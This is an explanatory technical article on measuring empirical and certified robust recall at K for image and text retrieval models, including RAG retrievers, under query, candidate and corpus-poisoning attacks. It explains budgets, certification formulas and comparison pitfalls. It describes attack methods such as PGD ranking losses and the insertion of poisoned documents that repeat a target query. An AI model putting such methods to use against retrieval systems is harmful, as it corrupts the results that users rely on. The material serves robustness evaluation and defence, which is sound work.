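# Empirical and certified robust recall at K for retrieval models under attack

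## Retrieval, recall at K and what an attacker can change

A retrieval model searches a stored collection for the items that best match a query. Shopping sites use them to find products that look like the one in a customer's photo. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems use them to fetch documents relevant to a question, then pass the documents to a language model, which writes the answer. The standard score is recall at K, which measures whether relevant items appear among the first K results.

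Small, deliberate changes to a query or to the collection can badly degrade retrieval results. Researchers therefore also report recall under attack. Empirical robust recall is measured by running attacks and counting the hits that survive, while certified robust recall is established by proof. Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how the model ranks items, what counts as a hit and how much the attacker may change.

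### From items to ranks

Most current retrieval models use an encoder, a neural network that turns an image or a text into a vector called its embedding, often a few hundred numbers long. The encoder is trained to give similar items nearby embeddings. To answer a query, the model computes the query's embedding, measures its distance to the embedding of every stored item and sorts the items from nearest to farthest. An item's position in that order is its rank. The stored items are called the candidate set, or the gallery in image retrieval and the corpus in text retrieval.

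Text models usually score similarity instead of distance. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design, in which one encoder embeds both queries and documents, the document embeddings are computed in advance, and the score is the dot product or cosine of two embeddings. For vectors of length one, both scores give the same order as distance, because the dot product equals the cosine and the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine.

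Text search also usually has a second stage. A fast first stage cuts millions of documents down to a few, and a slower model then re-ranks those few, typically by reading the query and each document together (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*). The re-ranking model outputs one relevance score per document, with no separate embeddings to compare. These scores still put the documents in order, so ranks and recall at K work as before.

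Suppose the query is a photo of a red kettle and the gallery holds six pictures. Two of them show the same kettle and are the relevant candidates. The distances in this example are invented.

| Candidate | Relevant? | Distance to the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | no | 0.42 | 1 |
| Kettle, front view | yes | 0.47 | 2 |
| Jug | no | 0.55 | 3 |
| Watering can | no | 0.71 | 4 |
| Kettle, side view | yes | 0.78 | 5 |
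| Toaster | no | 1.10 | 6 |

A candidate's rank is 1 plus the number of other candidates that are at least as close to the query. The query is a miss at K = 1, because the teapot takes the only place, and a hit at K = 2 and every larger K. Recall at K is the share of test queries with a hit in the first K places, so if 830 out of 1,000 queries have one, recall at K is 83%.

### Two scores with one name

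That calculation used one of two definitions of recall at K in use. Under the other, a query's score is the fraction of its relevant candidates that rank in the first K places. The kettle query then scores 0 at K = 1 and 1/2 at K = 2, and it reaches 1 only at K = 5 because the side view is ranked fifth.

The fraction version of recall at K cannot reach 100% when a query has more than K right answers. *SearchAD* (2026), a benchmark for finding rare objects in driving images, gives the example of a dataset with ten cat pictures, where a search for "cat" can reach a Recall@1 of at most 10%. Yet image retrieval papers routinely report Recall@1 above 90% on datasets with several right answers per query. *STIR* (Shabanov, Tarasov and Nikolenko, 2023) explains that those papers score whether at least one right answer appears. That score, which has the older name cumulative matching characteristics,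 equals the fraction version only when every query has exactly one right answer. *Three Things to Know about Deep Metric Learning* (Patel, Tolias and Matas, 2024) uses the fraction for its training objective and "at least one" for its benchmarks, and warns the reader about the difference.

Text retrieval papers also define recall at K inconsistently. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) defines Recall@k as the proportion of queries with at least one relevant document in the top k. *Benchmarking Google Embeddings 2 against Open-Source Models for Multilingual Dense Retrieval* (2026) defines it as the fraction of relevant passages found. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the first measure a separate name, Hit@K.

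How much this matters depends on the data. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores at K = 10 on a corpus of scientific claims (SciFact) and a medical corpus (NFCorpus). The figures below are for BM25, a classical keyword-matching method, before and after an attacker adds five documents aimed at each query.

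| Corpus | Condition | Fraction of relevant documents found | Queries with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | clean | 0.781 | 0.800 |
| SciFact | five documents added | 0.718 | 0.740 |
| NFCorpus | clean | 0.146 | 0.678 |
| NFCorpus | five documents added | 0.118 | 0.619 |

The two columns nearly agree on SciFact but differ by a factor of more than four on NFCorpus. Under the same attack on NFCorpus, the at-least-one score falls by 5.9 points and the fraction by only 2.8, but the fraction loses 19% of its original value and the at-least-one score 9%. Anyone comparing robustness figures from two papers should first check how each paper defines recall at K.

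Work on certified image retrieval uses the at-least-one version of recall at K. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, the first certified method for the task, score a query 1 if its first K neighbours include an item of the same class. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* adopts the same rule and extends it to robust recall. From here on, recall at K has this meaning unless the text names the fraction version. The at-least-one version is also more practical because it doesn't require the total number of relevant documents, which the fraction version uses as its denominator. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) note in *How Important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that this total is usually unknown in a large collection that keeps changing.

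The at-least-one score can also be very easy to satisfy. Some experiments in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* draw 1,000 candidates from datasets with ten classes and count every image of the query's class as relevant. Each query then has roughly a hundred relevant images, and an attacker has to keep all of them out of the first K places to cause a miss.

### Three ways in

In *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) divide attacks on image ranking by what the attacker can access. In a query attack, the attacker alters the query. The paper's example is a malicious advertising company that intercepts a shopper's photo on its way to the search engine. In a candidate attack, the attacker alters an item in the candidate set. For example, a seller might doctor a product's picture to raise it in the results, or doctor a competitor's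 picture to lower it.

An attack on the kettle photo moves one point in the embedding space, which changes all six distances in the table but doesn't affect other shoppers' queries. An attack on the jug picture changes only one distance in the table, but it also changes the jug's distance to every other query anyone submits.

An insertion attack adds new items to a collection without changing the query or the existing items. Researchers in text retrieval call this corpus poisoning. The attacker that Sung and colleagues model can publish documents that the system will index, but cannot change the query, the clean documents or the retriever. Each added document simply repeats the text of the target query, in most conditions with some further text attached. Anyone with a website can try this against a system that indexes pages from the open web.

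### An order instead of a label

Most research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model fail, concerns classifiers. A classifier assigns a label to one input, and the attacker succeeds by changing the label. A retrieval model ranks the whole candidate set, and each item's rank depends on where all the others are, so an attacker can produce the same change in rank in more than one way.

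In the kettle query at K = 3, the front view ranks second, so the query is a hit. To turn it into a miss, the attacker must get two more wrong items ahead of the front view. A demotion attack pushes the front view from 0.47 out to 0.75, behind the jug and the watering can. The side view, at 0.78, is also too far away to make the top three. A promotion attack leaves both kettles where they are and pulls the jug in to 0.45 and the watering can to 0.46. Either way, the top three are the teapot, the jug and the watering can. An insertion attack adds two new pictures closer than 0.47.

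In general, if the nearest relevant candidate has rank r, the attacker must get K − r + 1 more wrong items ahead of it. In the example, the attacker needs four more at K = 5, but only three are left. No change to the query or the stored pictures, however large, can therefore produce a miss at that K. The attacker would have to insert new wrong items. When the candidate set is small and K is large, a robust recall figure may reflect this limit more than it reflects the encoder.

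Sung and colleagues tested a hybrid of keyword and semantic search on SciFact. On the clean corpus, it returned at least one relevant document in the top ten for 66.3% of queries. This fell to 64.7% with one added document per query, 59.3% with three and 54.7% with five. The first added document does little harm because it can leave a query with no relevant document in the top ten only if the highest-ranked relevant document was tenth.

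Some threat models cover only one of these routes. *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Ranking Attack for Neural Ranking Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers only attackers who rewrite documents ranked below K to move them into the top K. Its definition excludes a seller who pushes a competitor's listing down the ranking.

How serious a miss is depends on K. At K = 1, a successful attack may only push the right image to second or third place, which *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) argues has limited effect on the overall system. Even without an attacker, many right answers rank just below first place. One model that Shabanov and colleagues test on clothing photos ranks a correct item first for 92.1% of queries and in the top five for 97.6%.

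### Budgets

An attacker with no limits could replace the kettle photo with a photo of a toaster, and no model should be expected to return kettles for it. A perturbation budget prevents this by limiting how far the altered input can be from the original.

For images, the most common budget is the l-infinity ball, which lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* tests ε = 0.1 and 0.2 on small greyscale images of digits and clothes, and 2/255 and 3/255 on small colour photos. The budgets for colour photos equal two or three steps on the 0-to-255 scale that image files commonly use, and changes that small are hard to see. A shift of 0.2 is a fifth of the way from black to white, and people would notice it on an ordinary photograph.

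The l2 ball instead limits the total Euclidean change: the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes may not exceed ε. On a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, an l2 budget of 1 lets the attacker turn one black pixel white or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.036 each. An l-infinity budget of 0.1 rules out the single-pixel change but allows the small shift. It also allows a shift of 0.1 at every pixel, which has a Euclidean length of 2.8 and so exceeds the l2 budget. Because the same ε allows quite different changes under the two balls, readers can't interpret a robust recall figure without knowing which ball was used.

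Text has no small steps of this kind, so the budget is a number of replaced words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker replace at most a share δ of a document's words, each with a synonym from a fixed list. In a 200-word document, δ = 0.1 allows 20 replacements. *RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sets a maximum of R words and does not assume that the defender knows the attacker's list. That is more realistic, but twenty unrestricted replacements can change what a document is about, and then a change in its rank may be correct. Both budgets limit replacements at existing word positions, so neither covers an attacker who inserts a sentence.

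The budget for an insertion attack is the number of items added, and it matters whether that number applies to one query or to the whole corpus. Sung and colleagues test their five-document attack on SciFact both ways. BM25 keeps a hit for 74% of queries when each query is tested with only its own five documents added, and for 55% when the documents for all 300 queries, 1,500 in total, are added together.

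### The worst case

For a given type of attack and budget, a query survives the worst case if every change the budget allows leaves at least one relevant candidate in the first K places. This need not be the same candidate each time. For example, the front view of the kettle may stay in the first K places under one change, and the side view under another. The true robust recall is the share of queries that survive.

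An attack is a much harsher test than the ordinary variation in users' queries. Li and colleagues also measure how well retrieval works when users misspell, reorder or paraphrase their queries without meaning any harm. An attacker studies the model before choosing a change, so a model that handles nearly all of these variations can still fail in the worst case.

The definition is even stricter for candidate and insertion attacks, because it uses the worst altered collection for each query separately, while a real attacker must choose one altered collection for all queries.

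Computing the true figure is usually infeasible. An l2 or l-infinity ball around an image contains far too many images to check, and a document in which 20 words have one synonym each has 2²⁰ versions, more than a million. Methods that avoid checking every version are also limited, because exact verification is NP-complete for classifiers built from standard ReLU units, and nobody knows an efficient general method for NP-complete problems. In practice, researchers either run attacks to search for a damaging change or prove, for as many queries as they can, that no such change exists.

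## What the empirical and the certified measure each claim

*Certified Defense for Content Based Image Retrieval* (Kakizaki, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2023) defines certified robustness for image rankings. The extended journal version, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (January 2025), gives formulas for both empirical and certified robust recall.

### The formulas, term by term

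Let C be the candidate set and Rank(q, c, C) the rank of candidate c for query q. A candidate is relevant if it has the same class label as the query. Ordinary recall at K is then:

Recall@K = the share of queries q for which some relevant c has Rank(q, c, C) ≤ K

Empirical robust recall, or ER-Recall@K, changes one term when the attack is on the query:

ER-Recall@K = the share of queries q for which some relevant c has Rank(q + δ(q), c, C) ≤ K

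Here δ(q) is the perturbation that the attack found for query q, added to the query's pixel values. In the paper's experiments, the attack is a 100-step search for a perturbation that moves one randomly chosen wrong image up the ranking. The formula uses the perturbation this search returns, even if a more damaging one exists.

A candidate attack leaves the query unchanged and replaces some of the images with attacked copies, giving an altered candidate set C′. The condition becomes Rank(q, c, C′) ≤ K.

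The certified formula depends on a property with the name (l_p, α, ε)-robustness. The l_p part is the type of ball, such as l2 or l-infinity, ε is its radius, and α is the number of places a candidate may move. The property holds for a query q and a candidate c if:

|Rank(q + δ, c, C) − Rank(q, c, C)| ≤ α for every δ of size at most ε

In the kettle example, the front view ranks second. If it has this property with α = 1 and an l-infinity radius of 2/255, no change of up to 2/255 per pixel can move it out of places 1 to 3. The version for candidate attacks lets every image in the candidate set change at once, each by up to ε, and limits how far c can move in the ranking in the same way.

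Certified robust recall, or CR-Recall@K, is:

CR-Recall@K = the share of queries q for which some relevant c has Rank(q, c, C) ≤ K and Ver(q, c, C) = True

The verification algorithm Ver returns True only if it can prove the property for c with α = K − Rank(q, c, C), the number of places c can fall and still be in the first K. At K = 3, the front view of the kettle can fall one place. Ver works from bounds on how much each distance can change, and it returns False whenever those bounds are too loose to prove the property. False can therefore mean that a damaging change exists, or only that Ver found no proof.

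The formula requires c to be both relevant and stable, but many certificates cover only stability. For example, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) certifies that the top result of an image–text search stays the same. A model that returns a toaster for the kettle photo under every allowed change would satisfy that guarantee, but the query would add nothing to CR-Recall@1. Top-K certificates for text rankers, such as the one from Liu and colleagues, also guarantee only that lower-ranked documents stay out of the first K places, whether or not the documents already there are relevant.

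### Why the true figure lies between them

In the same notation, the true robust recall for a query attack is:

True robust recall at K = the share of queries q for which, under every δ of size at most ε, some relevant c has Rank(q + δ, c, C) ≤ K

Take a query that counts towards certified recall. Its proof covers every δ within the budget, so it has a hit under all of them and also counts towards true robust recall. Now take a query that counts towards true robust recall. The attack's δ(q) is one of the changes within the budget, so the query has a hit under that change and counts towards empirical recall. Dividing all three counts by the same number of queries gives:

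certified ≤ true ≤ empirical

The argument for candidate attacks is the same, with altered candidate sets in place of altered queries.

Researchers who study classifiers use the same ordering. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that a stronger attack causes more errors and so gives a lower, tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy.

The ordering can also expose mistakes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports that a classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, is higher than its certified accuracy at every budget. If it had been lower, there would have been an error in the certificate or the attack. The result is only weak evidence that the certificates are right, because a faulty certificate goes unnoticed unless the attack breaks an input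 that it covers.

Recall without an attack is also an upper bound on true robust recall, because the budget always includes making no change. In principle, ER-Recall@K can exceed recall without an attack, because an attack that pulls the query towards one wrong image may also bring a relevant image into the first K places, turning a miss into a hit. Evaluators can avoid this by counting every query that missed before the attack as a miss afterwards. The empirical figure is then still an upper bound on true robust recall, and this correction can only bring it closer to the true value.

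### Ten queries

Suppose a test set has ten queries, K is 1 and the budget is an l2 change of 0.5. The model retrieves a relevant candidate for nine queries without an attack. The attack succeeds on two of these, and a verification algorithm proves that four others are safe.

| Number of queries | Without attack | Under the attack | Proof of safety | Truly robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | miss | miss | no | no |
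| 2 | hit | miss | no | no |
| 3 | hit | hit | no | unknown |
| 4 | hit | hit | yes | yes |

Seven of the ten queries survive the attack, so empirical robust recall is 0.7. Four of those seven are certified, so certified robust recall is 0.4. True robust recall must be 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, depending on how many of the three queries that survived without being certified are robust.

A stronger attack might break one of the undecided queries and lower the empirical figure to 0.6, while a tighter proof might prove another robust and raise the certified figure to 0.5. The four proved queries will withstand any attack within the budget, and no valid proof can cover the two that the attack broke.

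Sometimes almost every query that survives the attack is undecided. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* reports a model trained on adversarial examples that has a higher ER-Recall@K than an ordinary model but a CR-Recall@K at or near zero, even at larger K. A certified score this low means that the verification algorithm could prove almost nothing about the model, not that the model is fragile. Its true robust recall could be anywhere from near zero up to the empirical figure.

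### Certified recall at every radius

CR-Recall@K needs a budget chosen in advance. RetrievalGuard, the method of Wu and colleagues, instead computes a certified radius for each query and then reports the share of queries above any chosen radius r:

Recall@1(r) = (1/N) × the sum over all N queries x of R₁(x) × 1[r(x; g) > r]

R₁(x) is 1 if the nearest candidate has the same class as x, and 0 otherwise. The model g smooths the original encoder by averaging its embeddings of many noisy copies of an image. The certified radius r(x; g) is the radius of the largest l2 ball around x in which R₁ stays the same. The last factor is 1 if that radius exceeds r, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by R₁ excludes queries whose nearest candidate has the wrong class, since these can also have a positive radius.

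In the ten-query example, suppose the nine hits have radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.2. Recall@1(0.5) is 0.4, because four radii exceed 0.5. At r = 0.25 the score is 0.7, and at r = 1 it is 0.1. A plot of the score against r shows the score at any budget.

If the radii were exact, this curve would be the true robust recall. Wu and colleagues can compute only lower bounds on the radii, so their curve is a certified lower bound on that recall.

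Wu and colleagues note that Recall@1(0) equals ordinary Recall@1, but this holds only for exact radii. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, the smoothed model retrieves the right class for roughly 4% of samples by too small a margin to prove any radius. *Optimizing Certified Radius of Zero-shot Composed Image Retrieval via Text Guidance* (2026), which certifies searches that combine a picture with a text instruction, calls such cases abstentions. These queries are undecided even at the smallest budget, so the computed curve starts slightly below ordinary recall.

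### What must match

The survey *SoK* (2020) describes verification as giving a lower bound on robust accuracy against any attack "under certain conditions". The ordering of certified and empirical recall also depends on conditions, which published comparisons don't always meet.

Empirical and certified recall can be compared only when both describe the same model. RetrievalGuard's guarantee applies to the smoothed model, not to the encoder underneath it. An empirical recall of 0.2 from an attack on the bare encoder therefore doesn't contradict a certified recall of 0.4 for the smoothed model. Comparing a paper's highest empirical score with its highest certified score is also meaningless if they come from two differently trained models.

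The queries, the candidate set and the denominator must also match. Some papers report the share of initially correct inputs that stay correct under attack. In the ten-query example, that share is seven out of nine, or 0.78, instead of seven out of ten, or 0.7. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) avoids this mismatch for classifiers by dividing both the attacked and the certified count by the size of the whole validation set.

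The attack and the certificate need not have the same budget of allowed changes. Certified recall can be no higher than empirical recall as long as the certificate covers every change the attack can make. In the candidate-attack experiments of *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses*, the certificate allows all 1,000 candidate images to change, while the attack alters only 100 wrong ones. The gap between certified and empirical recall therefore partly reflects the 900 images the attack leaves alone, and overstates how much a better attack of the same kind or a better proof could achieve.

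*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares empirical and certified figures that have different budgets and denominators. The attack has an l-infinity budget, while the certificate covers an l2 ball of the same radius. The l-infinity ball contains that l2 ball and many changes with a larger l2 norm, so the attack could succeed on a certified input without contradicting the certificate. The empirical figure also excludes inputs that the model got wrong before the attack, while the certified figure counts them as failures.

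Empirical robustness is higher in every row of that comparison, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. The paper calls this a consistency check and attributes the large gap to a cautious statistical bound based on only 200 noisy samples. That may be the main cause, but the different denominators would produce a gap even if the bound were tight.

Certificates that rely on random sampling also need a stated error rate, because they occasionally certify a query that isn't robust, which a deterministic algorithm never does. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* caps this false-positive rate, β, at 0.01 per query and tests 100 queries. On average, at most one query receives a false certificate, which would raise certified recall by one percentage point. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

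To be 99% sure that the whole certified figure is valid, an evaluator could set β to 0.0001 for each query. With 1,000 candidates and the paper's formula, this increases the allowance for sampling error in each distance by only about 17%. Wu and colleagues also found that Recall@1(r) stays stable when they vary the error rate, which they write as α, although the CR formula uses α for allowed movement in rank.

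Even when all these conditions hold, the certified figure is computed on a labelled test set whose queries are known to be clean. A live query has no label and may already have been altered. *Position* (2025) argues that current certificates can't be used to tell clean inputs from attacked ones, because both kinds can receive a certificate. If the kettle photo has already been altered so that the toaster ranks first, a certificate computed around the altered photo may show only that the toaster's place is secure.

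### Where the CR formula is stricter than recall

A query is robust if at least one relevant candidate stays in the top K under every change, though it may be a different candidate each time. CR-Recall@K requires the same candidate to stay in the top K under all changes, so it can score a robust query as 0 even if the verification algorithm is perfect.

Suppose a shopper photographs the kettle from an angle between the front and side views. To keep the example small, suppose the attacker can make only two changes. The distances are invented.

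| Condition | Front view | Side view | Teapot | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.60 | front view |
| Change A | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.61 | front view |
| Change B | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 | side view |

At K = 1, the query is a hit in every row. But the front view loses first place under change B, and the side view wasn't first to begin with. Neither view meets the condition in the CR formula, so the query doesn't count toward CR.

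When one relevant candidate overtakes another, the formula treats it as if an irrelevant candidate had overtaken it. This matters most when K is small and each query has many relevant candidates. In the ten-class experiments, where each query has about a hundred relevant images, CR-Recall@1 requires one particular image to stay nearest, although any of the hundred would be a correct result. This requirement matters less at large K, which may partly explain why the certified scores of the paper's own training method are especially high there.

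In RetrievalGuard, Wu and colleagues compare the nearest relevant candidate only with irrelevant ones. They note that the nearest item may change as long as its class stays correct. Recall doesn't require an unchanged top result, and RetrievalGuard doesn't prove one, although *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* says it does.

The same idea works at larger K. We choose one relevant candidate and count the wrong candidates that could get ahead of it under some allowed change. If the count is at most K − 1, the query is safe. Even if the chosen candidate drops out of the first K places, at most K − 1 of the items in those places are wrong, so at least one is relevant. In the kettle example, the teapot never gets ahead of the front view, so the count is zero and the query passes at K = 1.

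This rule still follows a single relevant candidate, so it can miss some robust queries. If change B moved the front view to 0.62 and change A moved the side view to 0.63, each kettle would fall behind the teapot under one of the changes. The query would remain a hit under both, but the rule could not certify it by following either kettle alone. RetrievalGuard's proof would fail here too, because it tracks the relevant candidate that was nearest at the start. Fixing the candidate loses nothing when each query has a single right answer, as in the certificate for combined picture-and-text searches, which follows one target image.

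The CR formula also restricts upward movement too much, because the absolute value in (l_p, α, ε)-robustness limits how far a candidate may rise as well as how far it may fall. With α = K − Rank(q, c, C), the limits at K = 5 are as follows.

| Rank without attack | α | Ranks the formula allows under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 to 5 |
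| 5 | 0 | 5 only |

A relevant candidate that starts fifth fails if any allowed change might lift it to fourth, even though that move would improve the search result. The limit on rising has no effect when the original rank is at most (K + 1)/2. It therefore never matters at K = 1, and at larger K it matters only for queries with no certifiable candidate in the top half of the first K places.

In the original kettle example, the front view ranks second, behind the teapot, so at K = 2 it has α = 0. To certify it, the algorithm must prove that no change pushes the front view below second place and that the teapot, the wrong item, always stays ahead of it.

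The paper's explanation of the formula describes a simpler check, without the limit on rising, of whether c still ranks in the top K under attack. An implementation based on this explanation could therefore report a higher certified recall than one based on the printed formula, even with the same model and equally valid proofs. Anyone reproducing the scores should state which version they used.

### "Certified recall" without an attacker

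The phrase "certified recall" is also used in a sense unrelated to attacks. Large search systems rarely compute the distance from a query to every stored item. They use an approximate index, which examines only a small part of the collection and sometimes misses a near neighbour. Chávez (2026), in *SOLO*, calls a recall figure certified if it can be computed from the stored index without running the search.

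The SOLO index takes a random 2% of the stored items as reference points and lists every item under the few reference points nearest to it. For each query, it finds the nearest reference points, reads their lists and computes the exact distance to every item listed. Apart from ties, a true near neighbour therefore appears in the results exactly when it and the query share one of their nearest reference points.

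To compute the certificate, the operator samples real queries, finds their exact nearest neighbours by brute force and counts how many query–neighbour pairs share a reference point. On a web-search collection of 100 million passages, the computed recall matched the measured recall to within 0.0001 at all six settings tested, where recall ranged from 0.77 to 0.90.

That is an impressive prediction, but it concerns a different quantity. SOLO scores the fraction of an exact search's results that are found, whether or not those results are relevant. Chávez describes the certificate as "an identity, not a bound, and not a per-query statement". It gives the average recall over a particular distribution of queries, so it doesn't limit how far recall can fall when an attacker chooses the query.

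An index with an average recall of 99% can still fail badly on a few queries, and an attacker can look for those queries. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) notes that randomised search structures may succeed on one query and fail on a nearby one that an attacker picks. The paper studies searches for the most distant stored point. It combines several independently randomised copies of the structure so that, with high probability, all queries receive correct answers.

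Certified robust recall may not hold in a deployed system that uses approximate search, because the CR formula uses ranks over the whole candidate set. An approximate index can skip the relevant candidate for some altered query, causing a miss that the certificate rules out only for exact search. The certified figure applies to a deployed system only if it searches exactly or has a separate guarantee that its index finds the certified candidate under every allowed change.

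## Measuring robust recall by running attacks

To measure empirical robust recall, an evaluator first fixes the perturbation budget and decides whether to attack the queries, the stored items or both. The evaluator then chooses a loss, which is computed from the distances between embeddings and measures how close the attack is to success. An optimisation algorithm searches within the budget for the change that gives the best loss. Finally, the evaluator embeds the altered inputs, ranks the candidates again and counts the queries that still have a relevant candidate in the top K.

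The search optimizes the loss, and recall at K is computed only at the last step. The result therefore depends heavily on how well a good value of the loss predicts a miss.

### Replacing rank with distances

Most attacks on images use gradients. An encoder is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would change any smooth function of the embedding. Rank is a count, so it changes in jumps rather than smoothly. In the first kettle example, the jug ranks third at a distance of 0.55. If an attacker alters the jug picture so that its distance falls to 0.48, it still ranks third, but at 0.46 it ranks second. The gradient of the rank is zero everywhere except at these jumps, where it doesn't exist, so the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the pixels.

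*Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses for Content-Based Image Retrieval* therefore uses a substitute from earlier work on ranking attacks. To move a target candidate t up the ranking for query q, the attacker minimises:

L(δ) = the sum over all candidates c of [d(q + δ, t) − d(q + δ, c)]₊

Here d is the distance between two embeddings, and [x]₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Each term is a hinge that is positive only if the candidate c is closer to the query than the target t is, so the number of positive terms is the number of candidates ranked ahead of the target. The sum also reflects how much closer those candidates are. In a candidate attack, the attacker perturbs the target instead of the query and can add up the loss over several queries.

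With the jug at 0.55, the teapot contributes 0.13 to the loss and the front view of the kettle contributes 0.08, for a total of 0.21. Everything else is farther away than the jug and contributes nothing. Moving the jug to 0.48 leaves its rank unchanged but cuts the loss to 0.07, so the attacker can tell that the change helped. When the loss reaches zero, the jug is in first place or tied for it.

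A loss of zero guarantees a miss at K = 1, because a wrong image has taken the only place, but not at K = 3, where two other places remain. Part of the effort is also wasted, because more than half of the 0.21 comes from the teapot, and recall doesn't change when one wrong image overtakes another.

To push a relevant image down instead, the attacker swaps the two distances inside each hinge and again minimises the sum. Maximising the original sum fails for an image ranked first, because all its hinge terms are zero and stay zero under small changes, so the search has no gradient.

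An attacker can also target recall at K directly by minimising a loss equal to the distance to the K-th nearest wrong candidate minus the distance to the nearest relevant candidate. The query is a miss once this margin is zero or less. For the kettle at K = 3, the third-nearest wrong candidate is the watering can at 0.71 and the nearest relevant one is the front view at 0.47, so the attacker has to reduce the margin from 0.24 to zero. None of the image evaluations described below uses this loss for K above 1.

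### Projected gradient descent

The usual search algorithm is projected gradient descent (PGD). For an l-infinity budget of ε, it works as follows:

1. Start with no perturbation, or with a small random one inside the budget.
2. Embed the altered image, compute the loss and find its gradient with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a fixed step α, up or down, whichever improves the loss.
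4. Cut back any pixel whose total change exceeds ε, and keep all pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

For a loss that the attacker wants to raise, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write the update as:

new δ = Proj(δ + α × sign(gradient of the loss at δ))

Proj is the cutting back in step 4. The sign function discards the size of each gradient and keeps its direction. To lower a loss, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

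Suppose ε is 0.1 and α is 0.01. A pixel that moves up in every round reaches the limit after ten rounds. The eleventh round would bring its total change to 0.11, and the projection reduces that to 0.10. Later rounds can still move that pixel back down or adjust others. With an l2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole perturbation whenever its Euclidean length exceeds ε.

The attack's loss should use the same score that the system ranks by. Zhang and colleagues attacked CLIP, an encoder pair that places images and texts in one embedding space, by lowering the similarity between an image and a caption of the form "A photo of a {label}". In a comparison covering six animal classes, this similarity fell for every attacked image. Similarity to richer descriptions from a language model fell for only 64.8% of the same images, and a score that matches parts of the image to those descriptions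 fell for 28.6%. An evaluator who attacks one score and ranks by another may therefore measure mostly the mismatch between the two.

### A protocol in full

For its evaluation, *Deterministic and Probabilistic Certified Defenses* draws 1,000 queries and 1,000 candidates, without overlap, from the test images of each of three datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR10 (small colour photos).

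| Setting | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity budget ε | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2/255 and 3/255 |
| PGD steps | 100 | 100 |
| Step size | ε/10 | ε/10 |
| Query attack | promotes one random wrong image | promotes one random wrong image |
| Candidate attack | alters 100 random wrong images | alters 100 random wrong images |

In the query attack, PGD minimises the hinge sum for a single wrong target per query. This attacks recall at 1 directly and recall at larger K only indirectly. At K = 10, a miss requires ten wrong images to rank ahead of every image of the right class, but the loss promotes only one. Other wrong images may also move up the ranking if they lie near the target in the embedding space, as images of the target's class often do. The loss doesn't reward this, and penalises it when those images end up closer to the query than the target is.

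The candidate attack keeps the query fixed and uses PGD to alter 100 wrong images so that each ranks higher. This comes closer to the definition of a miss at larger K, because up to 100 wrong images can overtake the relevant ones at once. The attack leaves the relevant images unchanged, so it uses promotion but not demotion.

The two attacks also require very different amounts of computation. With 1,000 queries and 100 steps each, the query attack needs 100,000 gradient computations. For the candidate attack, the evaluator has to choose a new set of 100 images for each query, because the queries cover all ten classes and no single set is wrong for every query. If each set also gets its own perturbations, the attack needs 100,000 altered images and ten million gradient computations. The encoder in these experiments has only six layers. With a large modern encoder, an evaluator would probably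 have to test fewer queries or attack fewer candidates.

### An early large-scale test

In *ARIA*, Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) measured recall under attack on a much larger collection. They studied image attribution, the task of matching a picture found online to a trusted original. Their queries were edited photos, and the gallery held the originals plus two million stock photos. Each query had one correct match.

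The attack ran PGD for 50 steps with a budget of 8/255. The step size started at 4/255 and halved after each quarter of the run. The loss to be maximized was the squared distance between the embeddings of the attacked and original queries.

| Model | Recall at 1, no attack | Recall at 1, attacked | Recall at 100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attribution model | 80.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| New model, ordinary training | 88.6% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
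| New model, trained on attacked images | 91.6% | 85.1% | 89.9% |

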